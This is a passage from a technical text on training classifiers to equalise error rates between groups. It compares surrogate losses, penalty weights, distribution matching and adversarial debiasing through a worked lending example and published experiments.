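Because σ stays between 0 and 1, a single extreme score has little influence. In the example, the surrogate TPRs are 0.44 and 0.56, so the surrogate gap is 0.12. This has the same sign as the true gap of 0.50 but is much smaller.

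A steeper sigmoid follows the true rate more closely. Using σ(5r) gives surrogate TPRs of 0.255 and 0.745, which are almost exact, but the gradient fades faster away from the cut-off. At a score of −1, the slope is 0.20 with the ordinary sigmoid and 0.03 with the steeper one. The ordinary sigmoid's slope also fades further out, and at a score of −6 it is about a hundredth of its value at the cut-off. Creditworthy applicants whom the model confidently rejects therefore barely affect training, although they may be the ones the constraint is meant to help.

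A model can also close the surrogate gap by shrinking its scores, without changing any decisions. If every score in the example is a tenth as large, the surrogate gap falls to about 0.0003, while the TPRs remain 0.25 and 0.75. Shrinking the scores usually increases the training loss, which is lower when correct scores are confident, but a heavy penalty on the gap can outweigh that increase.

The sigmoid surrogate is neither convex nor concave, even for a linear model. Bendekgey and Sudderth found that it never became unstable but was slightly less accurate than their other surrogates on large data sets, which they suspect is due to extra local optima. They also note that 2σ(r) is always at least as large as the step function, which guarantees that the true gap is at most 1 plus twice the surrogate gap. This guarantee is weak, because ensuring a true gap of at most 0.05 would require a surrogate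 gap of −0.475.

### Bounding the gap from above and below

Zhang, Wu and Wu looked for surrogates that are convex and also guarantee something about the true gap. They worked mainly with demographic parity, but their appendix extends the method to equal opportunity by averaging over positives only. They begin by rewriting the gap as a sum:

TPR_A − TPR_B = (share of A's positives accepted) + (share of B's positives rejected) − 1

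They then replace each share with a hinge function, which is flat on one side of a bend and slopes in a straight line on the other. One choice of hinge gives an upper bound on the gap and another gives a lower bound:

- U = mean of max(0, 1 + f(x)) over positives in A + mean of max(0, 1 − f(x)) over positives in B − 1
- V = mean of min(1, f(x)) over positives in A + mean of min(1, −f(x)) over positives in B − 1

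For a linear model, U is convex and V is concave, so U ≤ c₁ and V ≥ −c₂ are both convex constraints.

These bounds are very loose. In the example, the true gap, TPR_A − TPR_B, is −0.50, while U is 1 and V is −2. A gap between two rates always lies between −1 and 1, so neither bound is informative. U also exceeds V by at least 2 for every model, because each applicant's upper hinge is at least 1 above the lower one. No model can therefore satisfy both constraints if a developer sets c₁ and c₂ to 0.05.

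Zhang, Wu and Wu correct the limits for this slack. They work out the lowest gap that any classifier could have on the data and the lowest value that U could take. For the hinge, they prove that the true gap is above its minimum by at most the amount that U is above its minimum. From this they derive a value of c₁ that guarantees any upper limit the developer wants, and they derive c₂ by a similar argument.

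Even the corrected limits can conflict. On the toy data set of Lohaus and colleagues, no classifier met both limits when the allowed gap was 1.13 or less in either direction. Since no gap can exceed 1, any limits that a classifier could meet there would not rule out any possible gap.

The method did better in experiments by Zhang, Wu and Wu on data sets of 48,842 and 60,420 people, with sex as the protected attribute and demographic parity as the criterion. It reached much smaller gaps than two constraints by Zafar and colleagues, one of which was the covariance over mistakes. Zhang, Wu and Wu got these results by varying c₁ and c₂, so the experiments support hinge constraints as a tunable heuristic but provide less evidence about the guarantee.

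Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the conflict by using only an upper bound. If the unconstrained model favours group A, the developer needs to lower TPR_A − TPR_B and can ignore the other direction at first. Their "log-sigmoid sum" replaces the hinge with a smooth curve:

mean of log₂(1 + e^f(x)) over positives in A + mean of log₂(1 + e^(−f(x))) over positives in B − 1

This surrogate is convex for a linear model and is never smaller than the true gap, TPR_A − TPR_B, but it is a loose bound. The example favours B, so the groups must be swapped, and the surrogate then equals 1.88 when the true gap is 0.50. A developer would rarely get it below 0.05, so Bendekgey and Sudderth instead add it to the loss with a weight and raise the weight until the true gap is small enough. In their experiments, the surrogate also made the models' probabilities less accurate, probably because it penalises confident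 scores.

### Reweighting the positives

Another surrogate from Bendekgey and Sudderth, the log-sigmoid difference, compares the mean logistic loss of the positives in each group. They state it for negatives, but swapping the labels gives a version for the TPR. If the model favours group A, the developer minimises

average loss over everyone + λ × (mean loss over positives in B − mean loss over positives in A)

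The surrogate and the training loss have the same form, so the penalty only changes how much each person counts. Of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants, a quarter are creditworthy people in group A and a tenth are creditworthy people in group B. With λ = 0.05, each creditworthy applicant gets a weight of 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.8 in group A and 1 + 0.05/0.1 = 1.5 in group B. Everyone else keeps a weight of 1.

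The difference between the two mean losses is neither convex nor concave, but the whole objective is a weighted logistic loss, which is convex for a linear model as long as no weight is negative. For the lender, no weight is negative up to λ = 0.25, where the weight on creditworthy applicants in group A reaches zero.

The developer must find λ by training several models and measuring their gaps. Bendekgey and Sudderth compared their surrogates with an older method that sets the weights before training, based on how many people in each group have each label. For demographic parity, the older method often narrowed the gap only slightly.

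Equal losses do not guarantee equal error rates. In the example with four positives per group, the mean logistic loss is 0.997 in both groups even though their error rates differ. The linear surrogate, Zafar and colleagues' covariance and the log-sigmoid difference all fail on this example because g(r) − g(−r) is proportional to r for each of them. Group B's scores are group A's with the signs reversed, so the surrogate gap is proportional to the sum of group A's scores, which is zero.

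### When the penalty overwhelms the loss

Some surrogates have a more dangerous failure, in which the penalty falls without limit and accuracy no longer influences training. The linear surrogate is the most vulnerable because raising an applicant's score always changes the surrogate by the same amount, even if the model already accepts that applicant.

Suppose 20 of the lender's creditworthy applicants in group B and 5 applicants who would default have a rare job that no creditworthy applicant in group A has. Raising the weight on that job by t adds 0.1t to the mean score of group B's positives, because 20 of the 200 have the job. Once t is large, only the loss on the 5 defaulters keeps growing, which adds about 5t/2,000 = 0.0025t to the average loss. If λ is above 0.025, the penalty falls faster than the loss rises, however large t becomes, so gradient descent increases the weight without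 limit. Group B's true TPR can rise by at most 0.10, since it stops rising when the model accepts all 20.

Bendekgey and Sudderth proved a general version of this for non-negative features. Each feature whose mean differs between the groups has a critical λ above which the objective has no minimum. On the Adult data set, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, the feature for working in protective services had a critical λ of about 0.066 under a demographic parity constraint. Above that value, the quality of the model's probabilities collapsed, but its accuracy barely changed because only 4% of people had such a job. A developer who uses the linear surrogate should therefore monitor the training loss as well as the accuracy.

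With Zafar and colleagues' covariance or the log-sigmoid difference, the training objective can fall without limit only if the weight λ exceeds the favoured group's positives as a share of the training data, which is 0.25 for the lender. Above that value, the model can keep lowering the objective by rejecting creditworthy applicants in group A by ever wider margins. In the experiments, this happened with the covariance on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, but never with the log-sigmoid difference. It cannot happen at any weight with the sigmoid or the log-sigmoid sum.

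A single outlier can do similar damage. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained logistic regression on synthetic data until the gap in acceptance rates was at most 0.03. Accuracy was 0.74 with both the linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid sum. After they added one extreme point, accuracy fell to 0.53 with the linear surrogate but did not change with the log-sigmoid sum.

### Flexible models make weak surrogates worse

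The more flexible a model is, the more easily it can lower a surrogate without changing the true rates. Lohaus and colleagues showed this with the linear surrogate for demographic parity, using 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases from Adult. They varied the tolerance and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. A tighter tolerance narrowed the true gap for simple models but had no effect for complex ones. A complex model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores a long way, which barely affects accuracy and leaves almost every decision unchanged.

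Neural networks did no better in Bendekgey and Sudderth's tests. They trained a large image network from scratch to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute. With the linear surrogate, the training objective diverged almost immediately, and the log-likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities fit the labels, was about 1,000 times worse than with the other surrogates. The problem was milder for networks that started from pre-trained parameters. Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute the problem to the network learning its own features, which allows it to form one that lowers the penalty.

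One remedy is to use the surrogate only in training and judge the result by the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues train several models, giving a convex surrogate a different weight in each. They prove that, for a strongly convex objective and under some technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with this weight. So if one weight produces a gap in favour of group A and another produces a gap in favour of group B, some weight in between produces no gap, and a binary search can find it.

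This search has nothing to find if the surrogate diverges before the gap changes sign, which Bendekgey and Sudderth showed can happen. The proof of continuity also doesn't cover neural networks. Keeping the objective convex can reduce accuracy. On a set of face images, the method of Lohaus and colleagues was much less accurate than a neural network. The proxy-Lagrangian method, explained in a later section, applies a similar idea within a single training run.

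### When minimising a surrogate gives the best fair rule

These failures leave open whether training on a surrogate can ever produce the right classifier. Song and colleagues answered this question for an ideal case with unlimited data and a model that can give every kind of applicant any score. They asked when minimising the training loss plus λ times a surrogate gap leads to the same decisions as the best rule under equal opportunity, whose cut-offs are derived in the previous section. Statisticians call this agreement Fisher consistency.

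The answer depends only on slopes at the cut-off. Let s₁ and s₀ be the slopes of the training loss there for a positive and a negative. The surrogate gap is minus the average of a fairness loss over the positives. Let q_A and q_B be the slopes of that fairness loss at the cut-off in each group. With α, ᾱ and π as in the previous section, let m = ᾱq_A + (1 − ᾱ)q_B. If the losses are convex and the combined objective is strictly convex, the decisions match when, and only when,

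- q_A − q_B < 0
- s₁ − s₀ = q_A − q_B + (λ/π)m
- αs₁ + (1 − α)s₀ = (λ/π)αm

The conditions are easy to interpret when m is zero, as it is in all of Song and colleagues' worked examples for equal opportunity. The first makes the penalty work in the right direction, so that raising a score increases the penalty more in group A than in group B. The second puts the two losses on the same scale, so that λ means the same in training as in the formula for the best rule. The third places the basic cut-off correctly, so that there is no net push up or down on the score of an applicant whose chance of repaying is exactly α and whose features favour neither group.

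Ordinary logistic regression with a suitably scaled difference in mean scores meets all three conditions if α is 0.5. The slopes of the logistic loss at the cut-off are then −0.5 and 0.5, so s₁ − s₀ is −1. The fairness loss is −(1 − ᾱ)f(x) in group A and ᾱf(x) in group B, so q_A − q_B is also −1.

The third condition fails at the 82% break-even point of the lender in the credit-score study, because 0.82 × (−0.5) + 0.18 × 0.5 = −0.32. The lender can fix this by multiplying the loss by 0.18 for positives and 0.82 for negatives. That halves s₁ − s₀ to −0.5, which breaks the second condition, so the lender must also double both multipliers.

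In practice the third condition matters more than the second. If only the second fails, training still finds a best rule, but for a different λ, and a developer who tunes λ by measuring the true gap will correct for this without noticing. If the third fails, the basic cut-off is wrong and no choice of λ can correct it.

The linear surrogate passes this test after failing many others because the theorem is about the minimum of the whole objective. The theorem does not imply that a surrogate gap of zero means a true gap of zero. It also assumes an unrestricted model, so it doesn't protect a linear model from outliers. It supports using the linear surrogate as a penalty whose weight the developer tunes against the true gap, but not setting a tolerance on the surrogate itself.

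Song and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's true objective can be from its minimum when training does not fully minimise the surrogate. For the hinge loss with α and ᾱ at 0.5, a model whose surrogate objective is within 0.01 of its minimum has a true objective within 0.01 of its minimum. For the exponential loss, which grows exponentially with the size of a mistake, the limit is about 0.10, provided that λ is no larger than π.

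### The largest safe weight

The theorem applies only if the objective has a minimum, which again limits λ. A linear penalty pulls on each score with a force proportional to λ. The hinge and logistic losses can only pull back with limited force, so if λ is too large, some scores drift off to infinity. Song and colleagues call the problem well posed when this doesn't happen. For the hinge loss under equal opportunity, when the model cannot see the group, the largest safe weight is π times the smaller of two quantities:

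- the lowest value of (1 − α) ÷ (η̄ − ᾱ) among applicants with η̄ > ᾱ
- the lowest value of (1 − η)α ÷ (η(ᾱ − η̄)) among applicants with η̄ < ᾱ

Here η is the applicant's chance of repaying, and η̄ is the probability that a creditworthy applicant with the same features belongs to group A.

For the invented lender, π is 0.35 and ᾱ is about 0.71. With α set to 0.5, an applicant with η = 0.8 and η̄ = 0.31 limits λ to 0.11. If that applicant's chance of repaying were 0.99, the limit would be 0.004. The penalty pushes up the scores of applicants who resemble group B, and only their risk of default holds those scores down, so λ must be very small when some of them are nearly certain to repay. No single limit works for every data set. With the exponential loss, every λ is safe because the slope of the loss grows without bound.

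### Evidence from simulations and credit data

Song and colleagues tested the theory for equal opportunity on simulated data, using the exponential loss and a model that took group membership as an input. They started from settings that met the theory's conditions, with α and ᾱ at 0.5 and λ at 0.3, and varied one at a time. With 20,000 cases and 20 repetitions, the model came closest to the best rule at the correct settings and got steadily worse on either side. In a second simulation, for demographic parity with the logistic loss, the largest safe weight was 1.1808, and errors rose steeply above it. Both simulations gave the models the true probabilities as inputs, which no lender has, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about ordinary training.

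Their credit-default study is more realistic. It used data on 150,000 borrowers, of whom 6.7% became seriously delinquent within two years, and compared people under 25 with everyone else. The model used age only in training. The label is 1 for borrowers who become seriously delinquent, so equal opportunity here means detecting them at the same rate in both age groups.

A standard model with the hinge loss missed every delinquent borrower, so Song and colleagues made a missed delinquency four times as costly as a false alarm. They then added the linear penalty:

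| Weight λ (hinge loss) | Gap in TPR | Average cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1273 | 0.0401 |
| 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0399 |
| 2 | 0.489 | higher |

The cost stayed almost flat up to λ = 1.1, and then the cost and the gap rose together as the penalty outweighed the loss. With the logistic loss, the gap fell to 0.0051 at about λ = 0.4, again with little increase in the cost. The logistic loss needed roughly half the weight, which fits the second condition, because it is half as steep at the cut-off as a hinge loss with the same multipliers.

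The nearly perfect figure of 0.0015 deserves caution. Only 1.4% of the borrowers were under 25, and the published shares imply that about 220 of those became delinquent, so few that chance alone moves the younger group's TPR by about three percentage points. Song and colleagues also picked λ = 0.9 from the same results they report. The study therefore cannot show that the remaining gap is below one percentage point. It is still good evidence that a linear penalty can remove most of a gap of 0.13 with little loss of performance, and that too large a weight can make the gap far worse than having no penalty.

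### The surrogates compared

The convexity column applies to a linear model.

| Surrogate for the TPR gap | Gradient | Convexity | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean score (Donini and colleagues) | Constant | Linear | Extreme scores hide rejections; ignores the intercept; runs away above a critical weight; may not affect complex models |
| Covariance over mistakes (Zafar and colleagues) | Comes only from rejected positives | Neither; a difference of convex functions | One wide miss counts as much as several narrow ones; can run away at large weights |
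| Sigmoid average | Strongest at the cut-off, fading on both sides | Neither | Shrinking the scores hides the gap; confident rejections barely affect training |
| Hinge bounds (Zhang, Wu and Wu) | Constant on each side of a bend | Upper bound convex, lower bound concave | Very loose; the two constraints can contradict each other |
| Log-sigmoid difference (Bendekgey and Sudderth) | Smooth, strongest for rejected positives | Neither, but the full logistic objective is convex while no case has a negative weight | Equal mean losses can hide unequal rates; could in theory run away at large weights |
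| Log-sigmoid sum (Bendekgey and Sudderth) | Smooth | Convex | Greatly overstates the gap; makes predicted probabilities less accurate |

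## Adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to add it to the training loss as a penalty with a fixed weight. The rest of the training code stays the same, which helps explain why penalties are so common.

### The penalised loss

For equal opportunity, the developer minimises one of these two sums:

- L(θ) + λ|TPR_A − TPR_B|
- L(θ) + λ(TPR_A − TPR_B)²

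Equalised odds needs a second gap with its own weight:

L(θ) + λ₁|TPR_A − TPR_B| + λ₂|TNR_A − TNR_B|

During training, surrogates replace the rates.

A penalty on the absolute gap in error rates is as steep at a gap of 0.001 as at 0.20, and its slope changes sign at zero, where it is undefined. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore tends to jump back and forth across zero. The slope of a squared penalty is twice the gap, so it shrinks smoothly as the gap closes. This makes training steadier, but the penalty does little to reduce a gap that is already small.

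Suppose the training loss depends on the gap d as (d − 0.20)², so the most accurate model has a gap of 0.20. With a squared penalty λd², where λ is the penalty weight, the sum of the loss and penalty is lowest at d = 0.20/(1 + λ). A weight of 1 leaves a gap of 0.10, a weight of 9 leaves 0.02, and no weight closes the gap completely. With an absolute penalty λ|d|, the minimum is at d = 0.20 − λ/2 until the gap reaches zero at a weight of 0.4, and the gap stays at zero for any larger weight.

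### How a penalty reweights cases

A penalty changes how much each correct decision lowers the loss. Suppose the lender in this example averages its errors over all 2,000 applicants, so each correct decision lowers the loss by 1/2,000 = 0.0005. It then adds to the loss 0.1 times the absolute gap in true positive rate (TPR) between groups.

Accepting one more creditworthy applicant in group B raises that group's TPR by 1/200 and cuts the penalty by 0.1/200 = 0.0005. The decision is now worth 0.0010 in total. In group A, the same decision raises the TPR by 1/500 and widens the gap, which adds 0.0002 to the penalty and leaves a value of 0.0003. With N cases in all, and n_A and n_B positives in the two groups, the general formulas are

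- value of accepting a positive in A = 1/N − λ/n_A
- value of accepting a positive in B = 1/N + λ/n_B

Applicants who would default don't affect the TPR, so the value of decisions about them doesn't change until the lender adds a TNR term to the loss. Group B has the higher TNR, so giving the TNR gap a weight of 0.1 makes correct rejections worth more in group A and less in group B.

| | Error only | With TPR gap | With TPR and TNR gaps |
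|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a positive in A | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Accepting a positive in B | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Rejecting a negative in A | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Rejecting a negative in B | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Cut-off in A | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cut-off in B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The last two rows give the chance of repaying above which accepting an applicant is better than rejecting them, if the model takes the applicant's group as an input. Setting λ/π to 0.7 in the formula that Song and colleagues restate for the best rule gives the same cut-offs as the middle column.

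At first, both penalty terms push the lender's cut-offs in the same direction, because the model is stricter with group B on both measures. But lowering group B's cut-off also lowers its TNR. Once its TNR falls below group A's, the TNR term pushes the other way, and training may settle on a compromise that leaves both gaps open.

The previous section's limit on the lender's weight also follows from these formulas. At λ = 500/2,000 = 0.25, the value of accepting a positive in group A falls to zero. Above that, training rewards rejecting people in group A who would repay, however high their predicted probability of repaying. If the gap changes sign, group B becomes the favoured group, and its limit is only 200/2,000 = 0.10. A squared penalty acts like an absolute one with a weight of 2λ times the gap, so its effect on these values shrinks as the gap closes.

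### Penalising the difference in mean scores

Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, added two penalties to logistic regression, one for the gap in false positive rates between groups and one for the gap in false negative rates. Each penalty uses the difference in mean score between the groups, over negatives for the first and positives for the second, which is the linear surrogate from the previous section. They tried both the absolute and the squared difference.

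They used the surrogate only to generate candidates. They raised the weight step by step from zero and trained a model at each value. They then picked the model with the lowest sum of true error rate and true gaps on the training data, and measured it on separate test data. The table shows their results for COMPAS, with 5,278 people and race as the protected attribute.

| | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in false negative rate |
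|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Absolute penalties | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Squared penalties | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Covariance over mistakes (Zafar and colleagues) | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Threshold adjustment (Hardt and colleagues) | 0.645 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows come from earlier experiments by Zafar and colleagues, who tuned those methods on the test data. That should have improved the older methods' results, so the comparison is, if anything, biased against the penalties. When Bechavod and Ligett also adjusted the thresholds of their penalised model, both gaps fell to 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.659.

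Accuracy fell more on the Adult income data, where the absolute penalties lowered it from 0.800 to 0.776 while cutting the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 0.39 to 0.04. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone is about 75% accurate. The penalties removed roughly half of the trained model's advantage over that baseline.

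Bechavod and Ligett also give an example in which a penalty does far better than threshold adjustment. Suppose a lender knows only an applicant's group, which matches the true label 90% of the time, and one other yes-or-no feature, which matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate model uses the group alone and errs in 10% of cases. Because its decisions depend only on the group, adjusting them to meet equalised odds raises the error rate to 50%, the same as guessing at random. A heavy enough penalty during training makes the model use the other feature instead, which satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 20%.

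### Correcting groups or individuals

The penalties described so far treat all positives in a group alike. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) describe *fairret*, a PyTorch library that offers both this kind of penalty and a more selective one.

The library's "violation" penalties divide each group's rate by the overall rate and penalise the ratio's distance from 1. The invented lender's overall TPR is 0.74, so group A's TPR is 8% above it and group B's is 19% below. The division stops a model from lowering the penalty by reducing every group's rate by the same proportion. These penalties mostly push all of a group's scores up or down together.

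The library's "projection" penalties first use an optimiser to look for the scores closest to the model's current ones that would give every group the current overall rate. Training then treats those scores as fixed targets and penalises the model's distance from them. This projection moves scores, whereas the one introduced earlier moves the model's parameters. Because each person has their own target, the penalty pushes some scores in a group more than others.

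Buyl and colleagues tested projection and violation penalties on four data sets, using a neural network, several protected attributes at once and ten repetitions. For equal opportunity, both penalties reduced the gaps with little loss in the model's ability to rank positives above negatives, and the projection penalty did clearly better. Neither worked well for equalising precision, and the projection penalty often widened the gap.

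The reweighting formulas suggest why equal opportunity is easier to enforce than equal precision. The number of creditworthy applicants in a group doesn't depend on the model, so accepting one more of them raises the group's TPR by a fixed amount. Precision divides by the number of accepted applicants, which does depend on the model, so the effect of each acceptance varies with the other decisions.

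### Matching whole distributions of scores

A penalty on mean scores misses differences that cancel out. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, compared the whole distribution of scores instead. They worked at Google and called their framework MinDiff. Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), applies only to people with the same true label. For equal opportunity in the lending example, these are the positives:

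MMD = mean similarity within A + mean similarity within B − 2 × mean similarity between A and B

One measure of similarity between scores s and t is exp(−(s − t)²/l²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l sets how quickly it falls. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, the terms in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) cancel and it is zero.

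In the previous section's example, group A's positives score 3, −1, −1 and −1, group B's score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and the linear surrogate misses a TPR gap of 0.50. With l = 1, the mean similarity is 0.625 within each group and 0.017 between them, so the MMD is 1.22 and the penalty detects the difference.

Prost and colleagues tested the method on Adult with a small neural network, averaging 20 training runs for each penalty weight. In their set-up a positive prediction harms the person, so they matched scores among negatives to equalise false positive rates. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and the gap in false positive rates was 0.12. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%. With an older penalty on the correlation between score and group, the gap never fell below 0.02, and accuracy dropped to about 65% at the largest weights.

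They also tried MMD on a large, unnamed production classifier. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, while overall performance stayed about the same. Such evidence from a system in use is rare, and it shows that even a good penalty can leave a large disparity.

Matching score distributions is a stricter condition than equal opportunity. If the positives in both groups have identical score distributions, the groups' TPRs are equal at every cut-off. This helps a lender who expects to change the cut-off later, but a lender with a fixed cut-off may lose accuracy without any benefit.

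### When a large model fits the training data perfectly

A penalty on error rates can stop working in a neural network large enough to memorise its training data. If the network labels every training case correctly, the TPR and TNR are both 1 in every group. The gaps between groups are then zero, and so is the penalty, even if the network's error rates on new cases differ widely between groups. A demographic parity penalty doesn't have this problem, because acceptance rates can differ between groups even when every prediction is correct.

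Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed this with MinDiff on two image data sets. In one, models had to spot blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and models trained without the penalty missed blond men far more often than blond women. The penalty narrowed the gap for small networks but did almost nothing for large ones.

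The remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Veldanda and colleagues tried stopping training early, penalising large parameters, and "flooding", which reverses the gradient of the training loss whenever that loss falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05. All three made large networks fairer than small ones. A developer who adds a fairness penalty to a large network's loss should measure the gap in error rates on data the network has not trained on, since a gap of zero on the training data may only mean that the network has memorised the answers.

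### An adversary that sees the true label

Another kind of penalty uses a second model, called an adversary, to predict a person's group. If the adversary receives only the classifier's score, training the classifier to make those predictions less accurate pushes it towards demographic parity. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, adapted this method to equalised odds by also giving the adversary the true label. The score then improves the adversary's predictions only if it carries information about the group beyond what the label provides. For equal opportunity, they train the adversary only on examples whose true label is positive.

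At each step, the adversary's parameters move to improve its guesses. The classifier's parameters move against

∇L_P − (the part of ∇L_P along ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the classifier's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and both gradients are with respect to the classifier's parameters. Removing the middle part prevents an improvement in accuracy from helping the adversary. The last part makes the adversary's task harder, and α sets how strongly.

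If the best possible adversary can't predict group membership better from the score and label than from the label alone, the classifier satisfies equalised odds. A related theorem in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) shows that when the adversary sees a network's internal features, the best adversary's performance sets an upper limit on the equalised-odds gap of any classifier built on those features. Both results require the best possible adversary, because a weaker one may fail even when error rates are unequal.

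Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell tested their method on Adult, using logistic regression for the classifier and a similarly simple adversary:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.070 |
| False negative rate | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.435 |
| High earners found | 325 of 590 | 327 of 590 | 2,062 of 3,256 | 1,840 of 3,256 |

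Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both gaps nearly closed. The gap in false negative rates narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and only two more high-earning women. We would expect this outcome from Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection in an earlier section, and we could not detect it from the gaps alone.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell report that neither remaining gap is statistically significant. But the test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so the results are also compatible with a gap of about five percentage points in the false negative rate.

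The method is also hard to train. At first it often got stuck on models closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell fixed this by raising α throughout training and shrinking the classifier's steps, but they warn that poor settings quickly make training diverge. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found similar trouble in *FFB*, a benchmark of 45,079 runs on 14 data sets. With the other methods, a larger weight generally gave a smaller gap, but adversarial training gave scattered results that were hard to control. They measured this mainly for demographic parity, so it is only indirect evidence about equalised odds. Still, a developer has little reason to try an adversary before a simpler penalty.

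### Choosing the weight

A developer usually knows the tolerance but not the penalty weight that achieves it. The weight depends on the scale of the loss. For the lender, a weight of 0.1 when the loss averages the 2,000 errors is equivalent to a weight of 200 when the loss adds them up. A good weight for one model or data set may therefore be useless for another. Equalised odds also requires the developer to choose two weights.

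The penalty's weight is usually chosen by trial and error. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes two baselines. One uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for checking, to find the smallest weight that meets the constraint. This takes many training runs. The other uses a very large weight, which risks giving up more accuracy than the tolerance requires.

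Ramirez and colleagues illustrate how much training it can take to find a suitable penalty weight. Their network had to use no more than half of its parameters. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% in use, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval between these weights on a logarithmic scale and needed seven full training runs to reach 50.5%, which was within their margin of one percentage point.

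In another test, a linear classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights tested, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The constrained solution had an accuracy of 84%. A weight that updates itself, the subject of the next section, reached it at 15 of 20 settings.

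This test shows that the useful range of weights can be narrow, but it doesn't rule out a weight that works. Each weight tried was more than double the one before, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well succeed. Neither test involved error rates across groups. The credit-default study by Song and colleagues did, and too large a weight made the gap in error rates much wider, so overshooting is a risk for equal opportunity as well.

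### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Sometimes a finer search cannot help. Suppose training can produce only three models for the lender:

| | Error rate | Gap in TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.160 | 0.05 |
| Model 3 | 0.165 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, Model 2 is the best choice. But no weight λ selects it when we minimise the error plus λ times the gap. Model 1 wins when λ is below 0.15 and Model 3 wins when it is above. At exactly 0.15, Models 1 and 3 tie at 0.165, while Model 2 scores 0.1675. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in a small non-convex problem with a continuous range of solutions, where every weight produces a solution that either ignores the constraint or satisfies it far more strictly than necessary.

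*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020) points out that most methods for fair training minimise such a weighted sum and so share this limitation. It proposes minimising the larger of the two weighted terms instead. If the lender rescales error and gap to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, the larger term is 1 for Models 1 and 3 but 0.83 for Model 2, so the method now selects Model 2. The developer still has to search for the weights that match a given tolerance.

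It is unclear how often this matters for equal opportunity. The problem doesn't arise for the best possible rule, because the loss of accuracy is convex in the gap. It can arise when the model is too simple to express that rule or when training gets stuck in a local minimum. A lender willing to choose between models at random could also avoid the problem. Using Model 3 for a random 75% of applicants and Model 1 for the rest gives an expected gap of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.1575, which is better than Model 2.

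### Penalties or constraints

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that developers with a firm requirement should solve the constrained problem instead of fixing a weight. They object that a penalty takes work to tune, cannot reach some trade-offs, and makes a requirement easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Lowering the weight loosens the requirement just as raising a tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 would, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas the change in tolerance is a visible decision that a regulator can question.

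This last argument is persuasive when nobody has written down a tolerance for the gap in error rates. It is much weaker when the developer sets a tolerance in advance, searches for a penalty weight that meets it and reports the resulting gap, because outsiders can then check the result whichever method produced it.

Penalties work with ordinary optimisers and need no extra variables, whereas constrained methods can oscillate or diverge when training is noisy and non-convex. Constraints also don't guarantee equal error rates on new data. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference with no clear threshold, and that it is often an adequate baseline. Kliachkin and colleagues include a penalty method in their census benchmark, which a later section covers.

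Much of the dispute disappears if the penalty covers only the part of the gap that exceeds the tolerance:

L(θ) + λ max(0, |TPR_A − TPR_B| − δ)

In the three-model example with δ = 0.05, this selects Model 2 at any weight above 0.17. With the toy loss (d − 0.20)², it gives a gap of exactly 0.05 at any weight of 0.3 or more. Once the weight is large enough, its exact value no longer affects the gap. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

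Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* that, for a broad class of non-convex problems, their algorithm with a large enough constant penalty weight gets close to a point that nearly meets the constraints and where no small permitted change would lower the loss much. Penalising the square of the amount by which a constraint is exceeded would require a much larger weight. They tested the method on constraints that compare true and false positive rates between groups, among other tasks.

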